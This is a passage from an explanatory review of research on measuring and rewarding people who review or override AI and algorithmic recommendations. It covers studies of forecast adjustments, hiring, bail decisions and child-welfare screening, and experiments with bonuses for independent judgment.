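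In other experiments, explanations have helped on one measure but not the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed important features. But they lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. Yet people overrode 37.7% of wrong recommendations when they saw explanations and 40.0% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An employer that tracked only the overall figure might have thought its reviewers had become better at catching errors.

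### Separating too much trust from trust in the wrong cases

Scoring each case by its outcome can be unfair, because following good advice sometimes turns out badly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares a person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case, the person's first judgment and the AI's recommendation, and chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right.

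Their framework compares four levels of performance. The table shows these levels for C's log, on the assumption that the ideal decision-maker can always tell who is right. The ideal level is therefore an upper limit on what anyone could achieve.

| | Right decisions out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: the better of the system alone and C alone | 9,800 |
| C's final decisions | 9,880 |
| Best result possible if C switches as often as now | 9,940 |
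| Benchmark: best result possible | 9,950 |

Combining advice and judgment could add 150 right decisions to the baseline, and C added 80. Guo and colleagues divide the missing 70 into two losses. Reliance loss comes from following the system too often or too seldom. C switched to the system's answer in 530 of 690 disagreements, and the system was right in 540, so reliance loss accounts for only 10 decisions, or 7% of the possible gain. Discrimination loss comes from following the system in the wrong cases, and it accounts for the other 60, or 40%. Telling C to trust the system more or less would therefore achieve little, and C instead needs better ways to recognize which recommendations are wrong.

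Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from a law school admission test. The participants followed the AI too often, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In a study of predictions about rearrest, people who judged before seeing the advice had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss than people who saw it from the start. In a third experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their judgments.

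That last result matters for setting targets, because a low score may reflect the job rather than the person if reviewers have little to add. The framework is also limited in practice because it requires a genuine first judgment and assumes that the final answer is either the person's or the AI's. It does not cover a teacher who first gives a 7, sees a recommended 5 and settles on a 6.

### Forecast value added

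Companies that predict demand for their products have a score that works for numerical forecasts. Software forecasts each product's sales, and a planner can adjust the figure. Forecast value added is the error of the automatic forecast minus the error of the adjusted one. Suppose the software predicts 600 units, the planner raises the forecast to 650, and the company sells 580. The software was off by 3.4% and the planner by 12.1%, so the planner's forecast value added is −8.6 percentage points.

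Planners are easier to score than most reviewers because the software's original forecast stays on file and sales figures arrive within weeks for every product, whether or not anyone adjusted its forecast.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. On average, staff adjusted 75% of the forecasts. The drug company held 17 meetings a month to review them, which took about 80 hours of staff time. At the three companies other than the retailer, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points.

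Large adjustments usually improved accuracy, while small ones had little effect or made it worse. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people risk a large change only when they have solid information, such as news of a coming promotion, and that they make many small ones to show they are doing their job. Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones, and more than a third of the upward ones went in the wrong direction. If the three companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the improvement would have been over 20 points instead of 3.6.

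Percentage errors exaggerate this contrast, because a forecast can be at most 100% too low but can be too high by any percentage. But the contrast also appeared in median errors, which a few extreme cases hardly affect. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) analyzed the data, attributed the contrast to a general bias toward optimism, and developed statistical models to remove that bias.

The retailer's planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, which is more than the company expects to sell. Their upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%, but this score compared their answers with the wrong target. Fildes and Goodwin still criticize the planners for never defining what they were forecasting or how often it was acceptable to run out of stock.

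*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), a larger analysis of about 147,000 forecasts from six studies, confirms that the gains are modest. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to reduce accuracy, while large downward ones tended to improve it. There was little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. Correcting the adjusted forecasts for the planners' usual bias improved them, so a company can benefit from the score without paying or penalizing anyone.

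### Whether overrides help in practice

In many jobs, the results of an override are harder to measure than sales. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call center work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they preferred. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired someone while a higher-rated applicant was not hired. They judged hires mainly by how long each one stayed, because turnover was costly and the median employee left after 99 days.

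Managers made an average of 22% of the exceptions open to them. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people whose stays were about 6% shorter, even after adjustment for location and applicant quality. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign, in output data from some of the firms, that managers were accepting shorter stays to get more productive workers.

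The firms' records did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would seem to have overruled the test. The result held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this was less likely to have happened. They also compared red applicants hired as exceptions with higher-rated applicants whom the same managers had passed over and then hired in a later month. The passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds, and the passed-over yellows about 12% longer. This is good evidence that frequent exceptions were a bad sign, though some individual exceptions may have been wise.

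Overrides can also be harmful on average but useful for some decisions. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, studied merchants at a car parts retailer who could overrule a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. But the merchants did better than the tool with products whose sales were still growing, and worse with mature and declining ones. Past sales are probably a poor guide to a growing product, so the merchants' own knowledge may have been more useful there. A single score per merchant would have hidden this difference, and a ban on overrides would have prevented the beneficial ones too.

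Individual reviewers can differ just as much. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, and judges overrode it in 18% of cases. By law, judges could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial.

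A judge who detains more people will usually see less misconduct among those released, without being any better at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share. On average, the judges' rate was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90–10 split in the 2025 *Review of Economic Studies* version.

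The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for similar defendants, so their override rates would not have identified them. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

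Pressure on judges can change how often they agree with the algorithm without improving their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow detention recommendations just before the vote, but misconduct rates hardly changed.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a fault in a program that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to help staff decide which calls about possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. The program gives each case a risk score from 1 to 20, and staff need a supervisor's approval to dismiss the cases it rates as most serious. After its launch in 2016, the program miscalculated some of its inputs and showed wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores staff should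 have seen.

Staff investigated 66% of all cases that the program marked as needing a supervisor's approval to dismiss, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They also noticed risks that the program had understated. Among cases with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated cases with understated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

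Unlike many reviewers, these workers heard the calls, could look up the correct records themselves and had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. The fault also produced errors that someone with the records could detect. The study is therefore weaker evidence about errors in a prediction made from correct data.

### Too few overrides to judge one person

These studies draw on thousands of decisions, but an employer may have to score someone who has made only a few overrides. In 1,000 cases from the invented caseload, B would make about 12 correct overrides and 18 wrongful ones, and C would make about 12 and 4. If missed errors and wrongful overrides count equally, B would outscore C by chance only about 2% of the time. The scores become less dependable as missed errors become more serious. If a missed error counts five times as much as a wrongful override, B would outscore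 C about 29% of the time, because each score then depends mostly on how many of the rare errors the reviewer happened to see and catch.

The employer can collect results for longer or use a statistical correction called shrinkage. Shrinkage moves each person's score toward the group average, with less reliable scores moving further. If the average is zero and the reliability is 0.5, a score of +8 becomes +4. This prevents an employer from making too much of a lucky month, but it also makes an excellent reviewer with few cases look ordinary.

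Angelova and colleagues faced this problem even with an average of about 600 cases per judge. They used a related method to estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but their estimates were generally too imprecise to identify which judges did. A court could use such results to decide whether to limit overrides in general, but it could not fairly use them to reward the best tenth of its judges.

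### Harder and easier caseloads

Two equally skilled reviewers can get very different scores if one receives more of the system's errors. A reviewer with C's hit rate and false-alarm rate would have a net override value of about +20 at equal costs if the system had made 100 errors in their 10,000 cases, and about +261 if it had made 500.

An employer can correct for this by applying each reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate to the same standard caseload, or by comparing reviewers only on similar cases, as Hoffman and colleagues did with managers at the same location. But neither method accounts for differences the records don't show. If a supervisor gives the most confusing cases to the best reviewer, that reviewer's hit rate will fall, and the employer may see only that the cases belong to the same category as everyone else's.

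Random assignment solves this problem on average. The bail court came close to random assignment because judges worked rotating shifts and heard whichever cases came up. However, an employer that assigns cases at random cannot send the difficult ones to specialists. A small caseload can still contain unusually hard cases by chance.

### Outcomes visible for only some decisions

Some wrongful overrides cannot be observed. When a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have missed a court date if released. A bank likewise never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. In the bail data, judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Since the algorithm recommended release in 84% of cases, more than half of all overrides were detentions, and nobody could observe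 whether those were correct. Because only releases could produce visible mistakes, a score based on such mistakes would have encouraged judges to detain more people.

Angelova and colleagues filled this gap by using differences in judges' release rates. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 80% have a misconduct rate of 14% among those they release, and judges who release 90% have a rate of 16%. If the trend continues, a judge who released everyone would have a rate of 18%, and so would the algorithm if it released all of these defendants. The researchers repeated this for many risk scores to compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

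Without the correction, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what the detained defendants would have done. But the method requires many reviewers, including some who approve almost everyone, and nearly random assignment of cases. It also assumes that the trend continues where there are few or no data, although several ways of extending it gave similar results. The method cannot show whether any particular detention was a mistake.

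A bank could get more direct evidence by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. It would lose money on some of them but learn how many good customers it turns away. A child protection agency could not ethically ignore a random sample of alarming calls. In Allegheny County, the record of services covers only families that staff chose to investigate, so it cannot show how many dismissed calls concerned children who needed help.

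### When the system influences the right answer

The standard for scoring overrides may depend on the system being overridden. De-Arteaga and colleagues judged most overrides by whether they agreed with the program's score after a software fault was corrected. This measures whether staff noticed the fault, not whether they were right about the child. A worker who heard something alarming on the phone and rightly disagreed with the corrected score would appear to have made a mistake.

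A recommendation can also determine which outcomes become known. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. A court that changes its algorithm will therefore also change which defendants are released and could commit misconduct, so scores from before and after the change may not be comparable.

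A sales forecast can affect the sales figures used to judge it. Suppose customers want 620 units of a product, the software forecasts 650, and a planner lowers this to 500. If the company then stocks 500, it sells 500. The planner's forecast looks perfect and the software's looks 150 too high, although the planner was off by 120 and the software by 30. A software forecast that is too low also looks perfect if the planner accepts it. This effect could explain some of the apparent success of downward adjustments where companies record sales instead of demand.

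The company can reduce the problem by recording when a product runs out and estimating how many more units it could have sold. In other kinds of review, blind audits work well for misread scans or miscalculated benefits, where the right answer existed before anyone acted. They work less well for predictions, because the decision can change the outcome. If the county investigates a family and the child stays safe, even a perfect record of the case will not show whether the child was ever in danger.

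## Experiments that pay reviewers to think independently or correct errors

An employer can use override scores to see which reviewers are helping, but needs an experiment that varies the reward to learn whether a different one would make them help more. Few such experiments exist. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) paid people extra for solving cases themselves instead of accepting an AI's answers.

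### Why a rational reviewer accepts too often

Their model gives the reviewer two options. The reviewer can accept the recommendation, which is right with probability P_AI, or solve the case alone and be right with probability P_H. A right decision earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and solving the case takes effort worth λ. The reviewer accepts if

$$P_{AI}\,\gamma - (1-P_{AI})\,\beta \;\ge\; P_H\,\gamma - (1-P_H)\,\beta - \lambda$$

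Adding β to both sides and dividing by γ + β gives

$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

Because effort is costly, the reviewer accepts some recommendations that are less reliable than their own judgment. A bonus θ for each right answer that the reviewer reaches alone adds θP_H to the value of solving. The bias disappears when this amount equals the cost of the effort, so the bonus should be

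$$\theta = \frac{\lambda}{P_H}$$

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer earns 1 for a right decision, loses 1 for a wrong one, and spends effort worth 0.3 to solve a case. A reviewer who would be right 90% of the time alone then accepts any recommendation with at least a 75% chance of being right. A bonus of 0.33 for each correct answer the reviewer reaches alone raises that threshold to 90%.

If the system is right 98% of the time and the reviewer cannot tell its weak cases from its strong ones, the reviewer should accept every recommendation, with or without the bonus. The bonus starts to matter when the reviewer can recognize some cases as doubtful, which also makes ordinary accuracy pay affordable. The model also leaves out much of what reviewers do, because its reviewer can only replace a recommendation, not look for a mistake in it.

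Whether the reviewer's behavior is a bias depends on who bears the effort and the consequences of mistakes. Suppose a recommendation has an 80% chance of being right. Solving the case raises the chance of a right answer to 90%, which is worth 0.2 in the example, but takes effort valued at 0.3. An organization that faces the same stakes and pays for the reviewer's time should prefer that the reviewer accept the recommendation. The bonus makes sense when a mistake harms the organization or its customers more than it harms the reviewer, as it often does.

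### A bonus on every case or only on doubtful ones

Holstein and colleagues recruited 180 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific. Each had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. The screen showed the AI's answer and its confidence on a four-level scale. Participants could accept the answer or click "solve" to choose a category on another screen that didn't show the AI's answer.

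The researchers selected the photographs so that the AI was right on half of them. People usually did better than the AI on ten, the AI did better on another ten, and neither did better on the remaining ten.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups of 60. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer, however they reached it. The other two earned 3 pence for each right answer, plus a bonus if they had clicked "solve" first. One of these groups could earn a 3 pence bonus on every photograph, and the other could earn a 6 pence bonus only on photographs where the AI's confidence was below 50%. Participants in every group could earn up to £1.80.

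| | No bonus | Bonus on every case | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| AI answers accepted without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Clicked "solve", then entered the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people accept far fewer answers, but accuracy hardly changed. Holstein and colleagues report both changes in accuracy as highly significant, with t values of about 6 and 5. The published paper adds effect sizes to the averages in the preprint (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), and these effect sizes cast doubt on the reported significance. Both are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, so with 60 people per group, an ordinary test would give a t value of about 0.5, far below the usual threshold of about 2.

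The discrepancy probably comes from the weights. The researchers gave more weight to participants whose results seemed more precise, and for accuracy, a typical participant's weight was about 110. A test that counted such a participant as 110 people would produce t values close to the reported ones. The fall in acceptance is large enough to be easily statistically significant in an ordinary test.

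The weights also exaggerate that fall. Under the formula, someone who accepts one answer in 25 can count about six times as much as someone who accepts half. Averaging the acceptance rates for the three kinds of photograph raises the figure from 13% to about 21% for the group with a bonus on every case, and from 20% to about 33% for the group with the targeted bonus.

The targeted bonus also seems to have slowed people down, and they reported a higher mental workload. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs completed gives about 15 right answers per person with the targeted bonus, compared with 16 without a bonus and 17 with a bonus on every case. An employer with a backlog might therefore prefer less accurate reviewers who get more cases right in total.

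The bonus on every case was more generous than the researchers intended. They assumed that solving a photograph takes 20 seconds, and set the bonus so that someone who solved every photograph would earn as much as someone who accepted every answer. But participants in that group averaged at most 11 seconds per photograph, even though they solved most of them. Both bonus groups also earned half the usual reward for accepting a right answer, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the bonus from that of the pay cut.

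### Collecting the bonus by copying the system

Participants earned the bonus for any correct answer they entered after clicking "solve", even if it matched the AI's. Someone who agreed with the AI could therefore click "solve", enter the same answer and collect the extra money. Some participants said in their comments that they had done this.

The copying rates in the table include honest agreement, because someone who solves a clear photograph on their own will often reach the same answer as the AI. People without a bonus had nothing to gain from copying but still entered the AI's answer after clicking "solve" 17.3% of the time. The results for each kind of photograph are more informative.

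| | No bonus | Bonus on every case | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI better than people:** accepted | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| **AI better than people:** final answer right | 81% | 84% | 87% |
| **People better than AI:** accepted | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| **People better than AI:** final answer right | 50% | 48% | 57% |

The AI was right on all ten photographs in the first category, which most people working alone found hard. Participants with a bonus on every case accepted only 30% of the AI's answers there, but 84% of their final answers were right. So in roughly 54% of cases, they must have clicked "solve" and entered the AI's answer. Without a bonus, the figure was about 8%. People working alone would have made many more mistakes, so much of the apparent independence probably came from remembering the AI's answers.

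Accuracy on these photographs did not fall when people accepted the AI's recommendation less often, because they could still use its answer after clicking "solve". Holstein and colleagues count the lower acceptance as a drawback of the bonuses, since people stopped relying on the AI where it was better, but the actual losses were wasted time and bonuses paid for copied answers. If the recommendation had been hidden, the same drop in reliance could have seriously reduced accuracy.

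The targeted bonus looks most useful on the photographs that people judged more accurately than the AI did, where accuracy rose from 50% to 57%. Employers would want this effect, but an ordinary significance test with 60 people per group would not distinguish it from chance.

In the hypothetical caseload of 10,000 recommendations, Reviewer A could click "solve" every time, copy the recommendation and collect 9,800 bonuses without catching any of the 200 errors. If the employer limited the bonus to 1,000 recognizably doubtful cases that included all 200 errors, A could still collect 800 bonuses by copying. The narrower bonus wastes less money, but to prevent copying, the employer has to pay for judgments made before reviewers see the recommendation, or pay only for correct overrides.

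### An accuracy bonus that changed little

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, offered a bonus for accuracy instead of independence. This is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct faulty suggestions when doing so took extra work. Participants checked ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. They believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them by hand. The first three figures were either all right or all wrong. The results cover the other seven, four of which were wrong.

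A randomly chosen half of the participants could earn £0.75 on top of £1.95 if they were among the most accurate 10%. This offer had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, the number of corrections, missed errors or wrongful corrections. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in the version published in the *Harvard Data Science Review*.

The experiment had enough participants that it would probably have detected an accuracy gain of more than two or three percentage points. It could easily have missed a gain of one point, which is all that Holstein and colleagues reported for their targeted bonus. The two experiments' accuracy results are therefore compatible. The experiments differ in how much participants changed their behavior, and Holstein and colleagues paid for a particular behavior.

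The accuracy bonus was also weak. An average participant had a one-in-ten chance of winning 75 pence, an expected value of 7.5 pence, or about 4% of expected pay. Participants who doubted they could beat 90% of the others had even less reason to try. In Holstein and colleagues' experiment, pay for performance averaged 81 pence, or 45% of total pay.

Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been doing their best, and that the task's difficulty limited their accuracy. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. For one table, the suggestion was right for a technical reason, and only 21% recognized this. A bonus cannot make up for missing knowledge within a few minutes, but that does not explain why the bonus failed to help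 with swapped digits, which careful checking should have caught.

Requiring corrections had a clearer effect than the bonus. Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to type missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), though the difference disappeared after adjusting for personal characteristics and time spent. In signal detection terms, the requirement probably raised people's threshold for rejecting a figure without changing their ability to spot errors.

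Many employers similarly make overriding more work than accepting by requiring a written reason only for overrides. Beck and colleagues suggest letting one person flag problems and another correct them. This would encourage more objections, including mistaken ones, so it suits work where missed errors are especially harmful.

Participants who were skeptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it. An employer should hesitate to hire skeptics on this basis, because four of the seven scored figures were wrong, and skepticism helps much less when the system is accurate.

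### Paying people to correct biased predictions

A bonus can also target one kind of error. In *Bias in Algorithm‐Assisted Decision‐Making*, Li and Fan ran two experiments with real-world data in which they paid people to find and correct biased algorithmic predictions. Compared with a control group, the incentive in the first experiment reduced bias without lowering predictive accuracy.

That comparison doesn't show whether the money mattered, because an offer to pay for finding bias also tells people what to look for. The second experiment compared the bias incentive with one for accuracy, so both groups had a financial reason to try. The bias incentive's advantage depended on people's "need for cognition", which is how much they like demanding mental work. Those who scored high reduced bias more.

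A bonus for correcting a specific type of error therefore seems to help some reviewers more than a general reward for being right. It might also lead them to neglect other errors. For example, an employer who paid only for corrections of biased loan refusals would need to check whether reviewers still caught misread incomes.

### Holding reviewers accountable

Employers can also make people answer for their decisions without paying them more. This pressure has to overcome a strong tendency to follow automated advice. In an experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*, students ran a simulated flight with an automated aid that gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that their gauges were always right and that the aid was not, but they followed an average of 3.92 of the six instructions.

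Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Wilkins cites this work as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes that little research on accountability has involved automation.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* also gives some support, from a smaller experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. Their decision aid was right 60% or 80% of the time. They made more errors with the less reliable aid, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable.

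Results with professional pilots were less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of highly automated aircraft through simulated flights and found that imposed accountability had no significant effect on performance. Professional pilots may already feel accountable, so an experimenter's instructions may make little difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this link only in an analysis after the experiment, and they had not assigned the feeling at random, so more careful pilots may simply feel more accountable.

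Telling people that they are responsible for a decision may not make them check more carefully. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Participants checked the applicants' information more thoroughly when they had read that the system could make errors, but not when they had read that they were responsible for the decision. Those who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants. A warning about errors gives reviewers a reason to look at the evidence, whereas a reminder of responsibility may only make them worry about the result.

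### Paying for surprising answers that others confirm

Most of these rewards require someone to know the right answer. Payment for agreeing with a colleague does not, but, as explained earlier, reviewers can earn it by copying the recommendation. In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) propose a "peer truth serum" that pays more when people agree on an unusual answer:

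$$\text{payment} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{c}{R(a)} & \text{if a randomly chosen colleague also answered } a\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

R(a) is the share of past answers that were a, and c sets the overall level of pay.

An employer could apply this to overrides. Suppose reviewers have overridden 2% of past recommendations and c is 1 cent. Two reviewers who independently override the same recommendation would earn 50 cents each, and two who both accept it would earn about 1 cent each. A reviewer who sees a clear error and thinks the other reviewer has a 60% chance of catching it can expect to earn 30 cents by overriding and 0.4 cents by accepting.

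The rule gives honest reviewers a reason to speak up, but it also rewards overriding on a weak suspicion. Overriding pays better whenever the colleague's chance of overriding is above 2%. At 5%, a reviewer can expect 2.5 cents for overriding and less than 1 cent for accepting, even though the recommendation is probably right. Faltings and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy only if a person's own answer is the one whose expected frequency has risen most compared with the past. That condition fails for a reviewer who has slight doubts but still considers the recommendation sound. The employer could use such payments to collect warnings for a second look, but should not let those warnings determine final decisions.

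Reviewers could also agree to override everything and earn 50 cents each time. Faltings and colleagues would prevent this by calculating R from the current group of tasks and keeping it secret. If everyone overrode everything, R would be 100% and the payment would fall to 1 cent. But reviewers who can talk to each other could still agree to override, for example, every case whose number ends in 7.

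Faltings and colleagues tested the idea on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers counted the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. The correct count was 34. Without a hint, the average answer was off by about 1. When the instructions said that such images contained an average of 60 devices, the average answer was off by 5.6. The researchers report that the peer truth serum corrected this bias and increased accuracy by up to 80%. Because workers might have misunderstood the formula, the researchers replaced it with simpler, approximate payments.

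The false hint resembles a wrong recommendation. But if the employer applied the formula to decisions instead of overrides, reviewers could again profit by copying the AI.

### Why the results differ

| | What earned the money | Size | Clues to when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein and colleagues | Right answers, with a bonus for clicking "solve" first | 45% of total pay on average | The photograph and the AI's confidence |
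| Beck and colleagues | Being among the most accurate 10% | About 4% of expected pay | The table and the reporting rules |
| Faltings and colleagues | Unusual answers that another worker confirmed | About 5 cents in total expected pay | The photograph |

The best-supported finding is that people do more of whatever earns the reward. When Holstein and colleagues paid people to click "solve", they clicked it much more often, but their accuracy improved only slightly, if at all. Beck and colleagues paid a bonus for accuracy, which did not favor any particular action, and behavior hardly changed.

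The size of the reward could also explain the difference, but neither experiment varied the amount paid for the same behavior. The amounts in the table are also hard to compare because participants spent about 50 seconds on each of the later tables in Beck and colleagues' experiment, but only about 11 or 12 seconds on each photograph in Holstein and colleagues' experiment.

Several results suggest that incentives work better when people know where or how the system fails. The targeted bonus showed people which photographs were doubtful, Li and Fan's incentive specified the kind of error to look for, and Kupfer and colleagues' warning increased checking without any bonus. But the information alone may explain much of the effect. Holstein and colleagues' participants without a bonus also saw the AI's confidence, and they accepted 22% of its answers where people were better, compared with 73%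 where the AI was better. A better test would show everyone the same confidence levels and place the bonuses at random.

Hardly any of this research has involved professionals whose employer changed their pay. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI, but it was limited to studies of paid online workers. Of these, 47 mention both base pay and a bonus, but most studies give no reason for the amounts they paid. The recruiters and loan specialists in the earlier experiments earned money for accuracy, but the payment rule was the same in every group, so those experiments cannot show what effect the payment had.

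The sessions were also short. Holstein and colleagues gave people five minutes, and the ten tables in Beck and colleagues' study took about nine minutes. Over several months, reviewers might get better at spotting errors, stop responding to the bonus, or find easier ways to collect it. An employer could test which of these happens by offering the bonus to randomly chosen teams for six months and planting both faulty and sound recommendations in every team's work.
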